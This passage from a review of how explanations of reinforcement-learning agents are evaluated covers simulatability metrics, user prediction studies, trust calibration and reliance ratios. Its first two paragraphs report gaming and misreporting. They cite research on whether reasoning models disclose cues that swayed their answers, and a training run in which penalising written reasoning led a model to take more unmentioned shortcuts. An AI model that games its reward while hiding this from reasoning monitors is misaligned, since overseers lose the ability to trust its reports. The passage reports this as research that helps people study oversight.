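To measure disclosure, a researcher has to know what influenced the decision, which is possible when the researcher adds the influence. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a model switched to the cued answer, they checked whether its reasoning described the cue's influence. Disclosure is the share of these switches for which it did. The test covers only the influences that researchers think to add, and a model that listed every possible influence would get a perfect score.

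Training can make a model disclose less without improving its behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent, so judging the model by how often it wrote about shortcuts would have wrongly suggested that it was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed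 about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

### Completeness against size

In 2013 Todd Kulesza and colleagues distinguished between an explanation's soundness (whether what it says is true of the system) and its completeness (whether it describes all of the system). The lander's single rule about the main engine can be sound but very incomplete. An engineer could add rules until they covered every state, but the explanation would then take much longer to read. An evaluation that measures completeness therefore also needs to measure the explanation's size or the effort of reading it.

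When a surrogate policy is a decision tree, researchers often count its nodes, as Bastani and colleagues did. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object that a reader follows only one path through the tree to find an action. They assess *simulatability*, which is how easily a person can work out the policy's action by following the explanation. Following Zachary Lipton, they separate the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. They estimate the first by the time a computer takes to calculate an action, and the second by the program's size in bytes.

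A decision tree with seven full levels contains 127 questions, but a reader answers only seven of them to find an action. A linear policy for the lander has four equations, one per command, each with eight inputs. To find any action, a reader must do all 32 multiplications, add up the results for each command and compare the four totals. The tree is quicker to use for a single action, but the linear policy may be shorter to read in full.

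Computing time also depends on the software. A neural network can run quickly because its program does many multiplications at once, which a human reader can't do. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, a step they call unfolding. Before unfolding, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when their sizes differed greatly. These scores contradict earlier studies in which people found small trees easier to understand than large ones.

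The experiment produced about 40,000 simplified policies by imitating existing neural networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games in which the agent receives a list of objects instead of an image. The policies were linear equations, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes, and the largest networks had two layers of 16 units. For each task, the researchers compared the best policy of each type on return, computing time and size.

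Trees were simpler than neural networks when measured by computing time, but networks could be simpler when measured by program size if both had a similar number of parameters. No type of policy had the best balance between simplicity and return on every task. A small network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree did best on Pong. Simpler programs did not always get lower returns, and only sufficiently simple policies solved Pong. But in Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, none of the simplified policies reached the target score. The number of inputs was the most useful predictor of both measures, accounting for 81% of the importance for computing time and 36% for program size.

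Kohler and colleagues compare policies by return, but agreement with the agent matters more for an explanation. The evidence that computing time and program size reflect human effort is also limited. They validate the two measures partly by showing that they lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. Only computing time clearly agrees with this finding. They match the program size results to Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree, which is not a result from a user study. Because the two measures can rank trees and networks in opposite orders, one of them was likely to support each view. In another check, both measures rose with the time a program needed to prove properties of small neural networks, but this compares one measure of computation with another.

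Some things that make a policy hard for people to read don't affect either measure, or affect it in the wrong direction. A computer multiplies 0.969 by −0.43 about as fast as it compares two numbers, but most people need far longer for the multiplication. Replacing the name "vertical_speed" with "x3" makes a program smaller but harder to understand. The two measures are useful for sorting thousands of candidates and rejecting programs that nobody could follow. They can't show that a person who reads one of the remaining programs will predict the agent's actions correctly.

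## Experiments on whether people can predict the agent

Computing time and program size only estimate how hard an explanation is to follow. Researchers test whether people learn anything from an explanation by showing it to participants and asking them questions about the agent. *Prediction accuracy* is the share of these questions that participants answer correctly.

Gyevnar and Towers describe four kinds of question. Each is unsuitable for some explanations, because participants can find the answer in the explanation without understanding the agent.

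| Question | Example for the lander | The explanation gives the answer away if it |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which command comes next? | states the command or lets people look it up |
| Goal | Is the agent trying to land or to stay in the air? | describes the reward |
| Sub-goal | Will it straighten up or slow down first? | names the intermediate step |
| Change that alters the action | What would make it leave the engine off? | is a counterfactual |

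Questions about the agent's next action are the easiest to write, since the researcher only has to run the policy and record what it does. But people can often guess the answer, and if the actions are continuous, the researcher has to offer a short list of options. Questions about the agent's goal require several agents, each with its own reward.

Sub-goals are closer to what a developer wants to know about a long episode, but they have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label them by hand. Gyevnar and Towers consider questions about sub-goals suitable for testing explanations that mention the next action or the final goal, because such explanations don't give away the answer. A written statement of intent still could. In their own example, a soldier announces that it will cross a bridge, which is the sub-goal.

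Some experiments deliberately let people consult the policy while they predict its action. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out a decision tree's action in Ms. Pacman while looking at the tree. This measures simulatability, and people could do well without remembering anything about the policy.

A researcher can test what people have learned from explanations by hiding the explanations before asking for predictions. In a user study from *RACCER* (2023), participants saw ten states of an agent that hunts a dragon on a small grid, each with the agent's action and two counterfactuals. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without any explanation, and repeated the exercise for a second agent.

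People predicted the agent correctly 76.2% of the time with counterfactuals from RACCER, which looks for states the agent can reach, and 70.9% of the time with counterfactuals from an image generator. If the two methods were equally helpful, a gap at least this large in RACCER's favour would be unlikely (p = 0.0185). But everyone also saw the agent's actions in the first ten states, and no group saw those actions without counterfactuals, so the study can't show how much either kind of counterfactual helped.

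### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues used goal questions to compare four explanation methods. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Energy pills let the player eat the ghosts for a while. Each agent had a different reward:

- *Eat dots:* +1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts:* +1 for each pill or ghost.
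- *Survive:* +0.5 for each step alive.
- *Lose a life:* −0.5 for each step alive.

One method showed a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training. Another used text and a chart to present the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action. One stated it in a sentence, and the other used SARFA to highlight the parts of the screen that influenced it.

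The 100 participants were members of the public from North America and the UK. Each answered 16 questions, four per method. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation, and participants picked one of the four goals. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. After each set of four questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

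| Explanation | Accuracy | People with at least three of four right | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past video | 53.0% | 44 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action stated | 28.7% | 8 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | about 5 | – | – |

Only the videos beat guessing for all four goals. The 34.9% for expected rewards depends heavily on the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three. Only that agent had negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign. To tell the others apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of that size and frequency.

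Accuracy for a single goal can also reflect a preference for one answer. With stated actions, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers. Someone who chose it that often regardless of the explanation would be right about 36% of the time for that agent. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive. Such a preference can't raise the overall score, because each goal was the correct answer equally often.

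With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues infer that people and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. They may be right, but if people had guessed at random, the same result would have occurred about a third of the time (0.75⁴).

The study had no condition without an explanation, although Gyevnar and Towers had recommended one earlier the same year. Towers and colleagues partly made up for this by pairing each of 20 game screens with all four agents, so the screen alone gave no clue to the goal. The 53.0% is therefore good evidence that the videos contained useful information. But the study did not test whether participants who simply watched the agent play would have done as well or better.

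Towers and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and with only four questions per method, careless mistakes could affect the results. The survey tested comprehension at the start but did not check attention later. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which may have made those goals harder to recognise. The researchers suggest training the agents for longer with stronger algorithms.

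### Confidence and ratings against accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer.

| Confidence | Similar past video | Expected rewards | Next action stated | SARFA saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
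| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |

*Accuracy at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.*

When people felt very confident, they were right 60.3% of the time with videos but 20.8% with stated actions. Across all four methods, people were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were correct.

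Towers and colleagues conclude that with stated actions, accuracy fell as confidence rose. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy was almost the same at the three middle confidence levels and only nine answers were "very unconfident". It is safer to conclude that confidence was unrelated to accuracy, which is still a serious problem for a developer who has to decide which conclusions to check.

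Towers and colleagues also found that ratings of ease and understanding did not track accuracy. Stated actions got nearly the same rating for understanding as videos (3.50 and 3.56), although participants were 24 points less accurate with stated actions. The chart of expected rewards came second in accuracy and last in both ratings. Participants were rating how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, so a clear sentence about the next move seems to have given many of them the false impression that they knew the goal.

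An older experiment found a mismatch in the other direction. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants saw five states for each of three Pac-Man agents, one trained to eat blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to avoid ghosts. They then named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. One group also saw a counterfactual image for each state. This group scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only the states. (Someone who named one object other than Pac-Man at random would average 0.6.)

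The group with the better understanding was not more satisfied. A one-sided test for higher satisfaction gave p = 0.996, which suggests that the group was less satisfied. A researcher who relied on satisfaction ratings would have rejected an explanation that doubled people's scores.

Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting people's ratings of explanations as well as measuring how accurately they answer. Ratings may predict whether people will adopt an explanation, and comparing them with accuracy shows whether the explanation misleads people. A user with strong but false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than one who saw no explanation.

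### Experiments from 2019 to 2022

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations that trace a chain from an action to the agent's goal. For example, an explanation might say that an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II builds supply depots because this helps it destroy more enemy units and buildings. The researchers specify which quantities affect which, and the method learns the strength of each effect while the agent trains.

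The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the game, and all but the group without explanations asked why the agent did or did not take certain actions. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
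|---|---|
| Short causal chain | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal chain | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Only the group given the short chain scored significantly higher than the group given no explanation (p = 0.006). The scoring inflates the weaker groups' results, because always answering "I don't know" would earn 8 points. When Madumal and colleagues removed the credit for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed. They correspond to about 68% correct predictions with the short chain and 53% with no explanation.

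A program that used the learned causal equations predicted the StarCraft agent's actions with up to 94.7% accuracy. The two tests used different situations, but the gap suggests that a model can predict an agent well without enabling its readers to do the same. Little of the benefit showed up in the questionnaires. People who saw the short chain rated their understanding only 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.497). Trust did not differ significantly either.

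*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, followed a tank that had to attack an object in one of the four quarters of a map. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the six types of expected reward, or both.

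At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which target the agent would choose, then saw its choice and the explanation for it. The explanation therefore couldn't reveal the current answer, but participants could use it to predict later ones. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored each description against a list of facts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

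Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none (p = 0.005). The reward bars also helped people find a flaw in the agent. In training, it had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it had learned to predict penalties for doing so even when it attacked enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars.

The predictions showed no such benefit. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. On a few others, no group did better than guessing. On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. If the explanations had no effect, this would happen on about one of the 14 decisions by chance, so three is only weak evidence that the explanations made predictions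 worse.

The researchers blame too much information. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the group with both explanations took longer than the separate times for the game, the maps and the bars added together. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. People who saw the bars also reported more mental effort than those who saw only the maps. The combined explanation would have looked like a clear success if Anderson and colleagues had collected only the descriptions.

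In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether it helps to describe a policy by its differences from a familiar one. Participants memorised the simple rule that a player called Alice followed to move through a maze. They then used decision trees to work out another player's moves. In a complete tree, every branch ended in a move, while some branches of a *contrastive* tree ended in "same as Alice".

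Contrastive trees were never significantly better than complete trees. People answered faster with complete trees whenever the contrastive tree was large, and they found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. Even when the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, people were not significantly faster with it. With contrastive trees, they also had to recall Alice's rule, which may have cancelled out the benefit of a smaller tree.

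The trees had at most ten endings, so contrastive explanations might still help with policies that are too large to show in full. The policies were also random rules, not trained agents. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tree. Depending on the condition, people answered 8% to 28% of the questions wrong, even with the tree on the screen.

### Images of the world the agent expected

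A *world model* is a network that predicts how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. Some agents learn one during training and use it to practise. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a second model that takes the action a user wanted and generates an image of how the world should have looked for the agent to choose it.

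In the experiment, 70 people watched videos of an agent that failed to make coffee properly in a simple game. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not use common sense to work out the answers. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right.

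All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with an image of what the agent had expected.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
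| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

These differences are large, and each is statistically significant. The group with images also reported more satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). Participants took about as long per scenario with the images (3.55 minutes) as without them (3.68 minutes), and the small difference could easily be chance.

The main objection is that the images nearly reveal the answer. If the image shows a stove in one place and the snapshot shows it in another, participants can find the change by comparing the two. Singh and colleagues also deliberately overfitted each agent to a single fixed layout. Images from an agent trained in many kitchens might be harder to use, because the agent would not have learned a single layout.

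The experiment is therefore strong evidence that such images help people find what has changed, but much weaker evidence that they help people predict the agent in a new situation, because participants never had to do so. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could also control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but did not test this. The increase in trust is hard to interpret because everyone had just watched the agent struggle with four tasks.

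### How the design affects the conclusion

The experiments differ in whether some participants saw no explanation and in whether participants could see the explanation while they answered. Both differences affect how the results should be interpreted.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Group without explanation | Explanation visible while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | Yes | No |
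| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Yes | No |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 51 | No | Yes |
| *RACCER* | 121 | No | No |
| *GANterfactual-RL* | 81 | Yes | Yes |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 | No | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 | Yes | Yes |

A group without explanations is usually a better baseline than the rate expected from guessing. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, people without images were right about four times as often as expected from guessing. If the researchers had compared the 64.9% accuracy with images only to the 6% expected from guessing, they would have credited the images with everything people could learn from the video. The baseline also has to match the question. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain statement of the next action can sometimes serve as the "no explanation" condition. By that standard, the 28.7% for stated actions is a rough baseline for the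 other methods in the goal experiment.

Repeated answers from one person can make a result look more certain than it is. A participant who misunderstands the task will probably get several questions wrong, so four answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from four people. A common approximation for the effective number of answers is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of answers, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Singh and colleagues collected 280 answers, four per person. If ρ were 0.2, these would be worth only 175 independent answers. Their combined test treats all 280 as independent, so it overstates the certainty. The separate tests for each scenario use one answer per person and avoid the problem. Madumal and colleagues avoid it too, by giving each participant a single total score.

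The questions also cover only a sample of the agent's decisions. Anderson and colleagues found that the same explanation could seem helpful at one decision and useless at another. A study with four scenarios may therefore give precise results for those four but a poor estimate for the rest of the agent's behaviour, however many people take part.

Comprehension checks remove people who don't understand the task, but they also change which people the results apply to. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions, and acknowledged that their findings may not apply to the general population. In the *RACCER* study, attention checks reduced the number of participants from 153 to 121. Towers and colleagues let people continue even if they got only one of two introductory questions right, which may have lowered accuracy for every method.

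Exclusions can also bias a comparison if they affect one group more than another. The *GANterfactual-RL* study recruited 30 people per group and excluded, among others, those who never looked at the counterfactual images. This left 23 people in the group with the best images and all 30 in the group without images. If the excluded people were less careful in general, part of the first group's higher score came from their removal. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis with everyone included.

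Finally, the participants may not resemble the people who will use the explanation. Singh and colleagues want to help users without technical training, so it was reasonable for them to recruit members of the public. But developers usually do the debugging, and few of these experiments recruited anyone with relevant expertise. An exception is *CausalXRL* (2026), which recruited eight experienced players of strategy games, although skill at a game is different from experience in training agents. The players predicted what would happen a few steps later in a match. They got 8 of 8 answers right with a diagram of causes and effects, and 4 of 8 with feature attributions and access to earlier states. The paper calls this evidence exploratory, and even if the 16 answers were independent, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

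Towers and colleagues present goal identification as a simulation of debugging, but their participants were members of the public. Understanding the chart of expected rewards, which got the lowest ratings, requires some idea of what a reward is and how an agent learns to maximise it. Developers know this and might do much better with the chart, so the ranking of the four methods may not hold for them.

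## Experiments on trust and on decisions about the agent

People who work with an agent have to decide when to rely on it. An engineer can let the lander fly or take the controls, and a doctor can follow an agent's advice about a dose or reject it. Researchers distinguish *trust*, an attitude that they usually measure with a questionnaire, from *reliance*, which is a behavior. *Trust calibration* is how closely people's trust in an agent, or their reliance on it, matches its reliability in each case.

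*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) observes that many studies assume explanations should increase trust. But an explanation can reveal a fault and give people a good reason to distrust the agent. A researcher who judges explanations by whether they increase trust would count that one as a failure.

### Why a higher rating is not better calibration

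Suppose participants estimate how often a lander will land safely, and an explanation raises their average estimate from 60% to 80%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often it lands safely.

| Actual success rate | Error before the explanation | Error after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 40% | 20 points | 40 points |

Trust rises by the same amount in every row, but calibration improves only for the lander that succeeds 80% of the time. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) therefore excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation. To be included, a study had to define how capable the system was and relate people's trust to that capability. Of more than 1,000 papers, 96 qualified, and none reported a field study.

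A trust rating from 1 to 5 is harder to interpret than an estimated success rate, because nobody knows what rating an agent that succeeds 80% of the time should get. Researchers can partly solve this by asking people to rate several agents of known reliability. An explanation has helped people tell good agents from bad ones if it widens the gap between their ratings, but has only made people more trusting if it raises all the ratings equally.

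A pilot who correctly estimates that the lander succeeds 80% of the time may still not know which landings will fail, and would then have no basis for deciding when to take over.

### Trust ratings in two studies of agents

Qian and colleagues included a "trust calibration task" in their study of decision trees that copy a Ms. Pacman agent, but they describe it in two different ways. When describing their method, they write that participants watch paired clips of the original policy and the copy, and rate their trust in each agent's decisions from 1 to 5. When describing the experiment, they write that the 50 participants work out the tree's action in four states and then give the tree a single overall rating.

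The clips could not test calibration well, because the tree keeps about 100% of the original agent's return. Equal ratings would be appropriate, but people who trust every agent would also give them. The single rating is even harder to interpret, because participants can follow the branches to learn which action the tree picks, but not whether that action is good. A high rating might only mean that the tree was easy to follow.

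Another problem is that the comprehension questions may not match the printed tree for the PPO agent, although Qian and colleagues state that they based all four on it. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, such as 6,909.615 for feature 2. But the printed tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the worked example continues with features 7 and 11, whose thresholds are 1.97 and 20.08. Features missing from the questions might be zero, but this is less likely because one question explicitly gives feature 4 as 0.000. The questions may come from an earlier version of the tree, in which case the answers would not show how well people can read the printed one.

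Qian and colleagues present the answers, response times and ratings as charts, without statistical analysis. They tested only one kind of surrogate in one game. They also didn't measure how much trust the tree deserved, so the study doesn't support their conclusion that the method preserves human trust.

*CausalXRL* has similar limits. The eight experienced strategy-game players used its cause-and-effect diagrams, then rated three statements about trust from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

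| Statement, in short | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The agents will act in accordance with the explanations | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | 4.00 |
| The explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | 4.75 |

None of these statements covers whether the agent plays well or whether the player would let it take over a match. The players also rated trust only for the diagrams, not for the feature attributions they used in the comparison, so the ratings can't show which explanation they trusted more. One player was at first confused by a loop in a diagram and accepted it as a sensible trade-off only after the experimenter helped. The ratings may partly reflect that help.

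The paper also reports a fidelity test in which the causal models correctly predicted the agent's action 86.0% of the time in a smaller version of the game. Strong agreement that the agent will follow the explanation is therefore reasonable on average. But a calibrated player would be less confident in states where the prediction is wrong, and *CausalXRL* did not test whether players were less confident in those states.

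### Trust compared with measured performance

A study of a skin-lesion classifier shows how to collect this evidence, although it did not involve reinforcement learning. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, recruited 418 people from the UK who each judged 15 predictions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. The five sets of cases had different proportions of right and wrong predictions, so the classifier was right more often for some participants than for others.

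For each case, participants rated their trust and the prediction's trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these judgments with the classifier's performance on the cases each person had seen. They paid a bonus for accurate estimates of quality, so participants had no reason to report especially high or low trust.

Participants also received one of five introductions to the classifier. Only the introduction that disclosed the classifier's limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in judgments of individual cases. It showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change both the prediction and the saliency map, which is the kind of information a stability test produces. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, and participants had difficulty separating trust, trustworthiness and accuracy.

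The set of cases accounted for much more of the variation than the introduction did. If two groups see agents of different quality, this difference could easily hide an explanation's effect or be mistaken for it. Reinforcement learning researchers could control for it by saving agents at several stages of training and showing each explanation with all of them.

Calibrated attitudes may not lead to calibrated behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about a computer adviser improved people's calibration but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but their answers explained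 only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The correlation also doesn't show whether the advice they followed was right.

### Reliance on right and wrong advice

The simplest behavioural measures are two error rates:

- *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that people follow.
- *Under-reliance* is the share of right advice that they reject.

These rates can give the agent credit or blame for decisions that people would have made anyway. If a pilot already planned to fire the main engine and the agent recommends the same, firing it is not evidence of reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then use only the cases in which exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the advice, is right:

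Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = (cases in which the person switches to the right advice) / (cases in which the person is first wrong and the advice is right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = (cases in which the person keeps the right answer) / (cases in which the person is first right and the advice is wrong)

Both ratios are 1 for a person who always makes the right choice between the two answers. Someone who follows all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores it all has the reverse.

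Suppose pilots choose a command for the lander, see the agent's advice and choose again. In 60 cases, the pilot's first choice differs from the agent's advice and one of the two is right. The agent's advice is right in 40 of these cases and the pilot's first choice in 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot switches to right advice (RAIR) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
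| Pilot keeps the right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct final decisions | 38 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

With the explanations, the pilots make 40 correct decisions, two more than without them, but they reject wrong advice half as often. A pilot who always followed the agent would also get 40 right.

The pilots' selectivity can be measured as the rate at which they switch to right advice minus the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. The difference is 15 points without explanations (75% − 60%) and 10 points with them (90% − 80%). With explanations, the pilots follow more advice but are slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow.

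The gain in correct decisions also depends on how often the agent is right. If the agent were right in 20 of the disagreements and the pilot in 40, the same ratios would give 31 correct decisions without explanations (15 + 16) and 26 with them (18 + 8). The overall benefit also depends on how serious each type of error is. If each useful switch saves 10 points and each harmful one causes a crash that loses 100, the explanations in the original example save 60 points and lose 400.

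Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment where 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. All of them received a classifier's predictions as advice, and one group also saw which words had influenced each prediction. The classifier was correct on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers selected 16 reviews so that half of the advice was wrong.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
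|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in RAIR is borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the decrease in RSR could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Trust hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed any effect on behaviour.

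In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no explanations switched in 29.6% of cases when the advice was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own answers either way. These rates suggest that people could not recognise wrong advice, although the researchers interpret the RSR of 71.9% as evidence that they could. People who saw highlighted words switched in 38.9% and 30.6% of cases, so they were somewhat more selective, but they still did not do significantly better than people working alone. The researchers conclude that neither group achieved appropriate reliance, which they define as outperforming both the person and the AI.

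Other explanations have produced a trade-off more like the one in the lander example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature attributions did, but a lower RSR than no explanation did. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with estimated ranges of 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase in RAIR and 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease in RSR.

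Explanations can also improve reliance overall without helping people detect bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper rightly warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

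*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats the ratios as one of three main approaches to measuring reliance and notes that little research has tested whether these approaches are valid across domains. The ratios also require people to give a first answer before they see the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on bad advice when they have to commit to their own judgment first, so an experiment that uses the ratios may underestimate over-reliance in a workplace where the advice appears immediately.

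Reinforcement learning has no list of right actions for computing the ratios. In a simulator, the researcher can instead restart from the same state, try both the person's action and the agent's, and compare the average returns. Cases with nearly equal returns should count as ties.

### Choosing an agent and deciding when to take over

Some experiments ask people to choose between agents instead of accepting or rejecting an agent's advice. In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by showing participants video summaries of Ms. Pacman agents with different levels of skill and asking which agent was better. Participants answered correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with simpler selections of clips.

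This is stronger evidence than a trust rating, because one agent is better, and trusting both equally doesn't help people choose it. *Decision accuracy*, here the share of people who choose the better agent, would be 50% if people guessed between two agents. It also depends on how different the agents are. Almost anyone can tell a lander that averages 220 points from one that always crashes, while choosing between averages of 220 and 210 is difficult and matters little. Researchers can account for this by also reporting the average return that people lose by choosing the worse agent. A wrong choice loses 10 points if the landers average 220 and 210, and 270 points if they average 220 and −50.

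The choice of clips can also affect the result. HIGHLIGHTS selects states using the agent's own action values, so the summary of a poorly trained agent may omit the states where its choice of action matters most. Two summaries might then differ in the situations they show as well as in how well the agents play. Showing both agents in the same states would separate these effects, but the clips would no longer be each agent's own summary.

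In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Sandy Huang and colleagues showed people the states that a policy treated as critical. This helped participants decide whether to use the policy and, if so, when to take control from it. For example, a driver who learns that a policy does not treat a braking car ahead as critical has a reason to watch for that situation and trust the policy less when it occurs.

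A person supervising an agent can err by taking control when the agent would have coped, or by leaving it in control when it is about to fail. Researchers have to report both errors, because someone who never lets the agent act would avoid the second error entirely. In a simulator, researchers can let the agent continue from the moment of each takeover and check whether it would have failed.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), Yael Septon and colleagues combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition and asked participants to identify the agents' priorities. Reward decomposition was generally more useful for this, but adding the summaries helped when the agents' preferences differed only slightly. Someone choosing an agent needs to know its priorities, but the task doesn't show whether people would then make the right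 choice, because an agent can have the right priorities and still perform badly.

### Doctors advised by a sepsis-treatment agent

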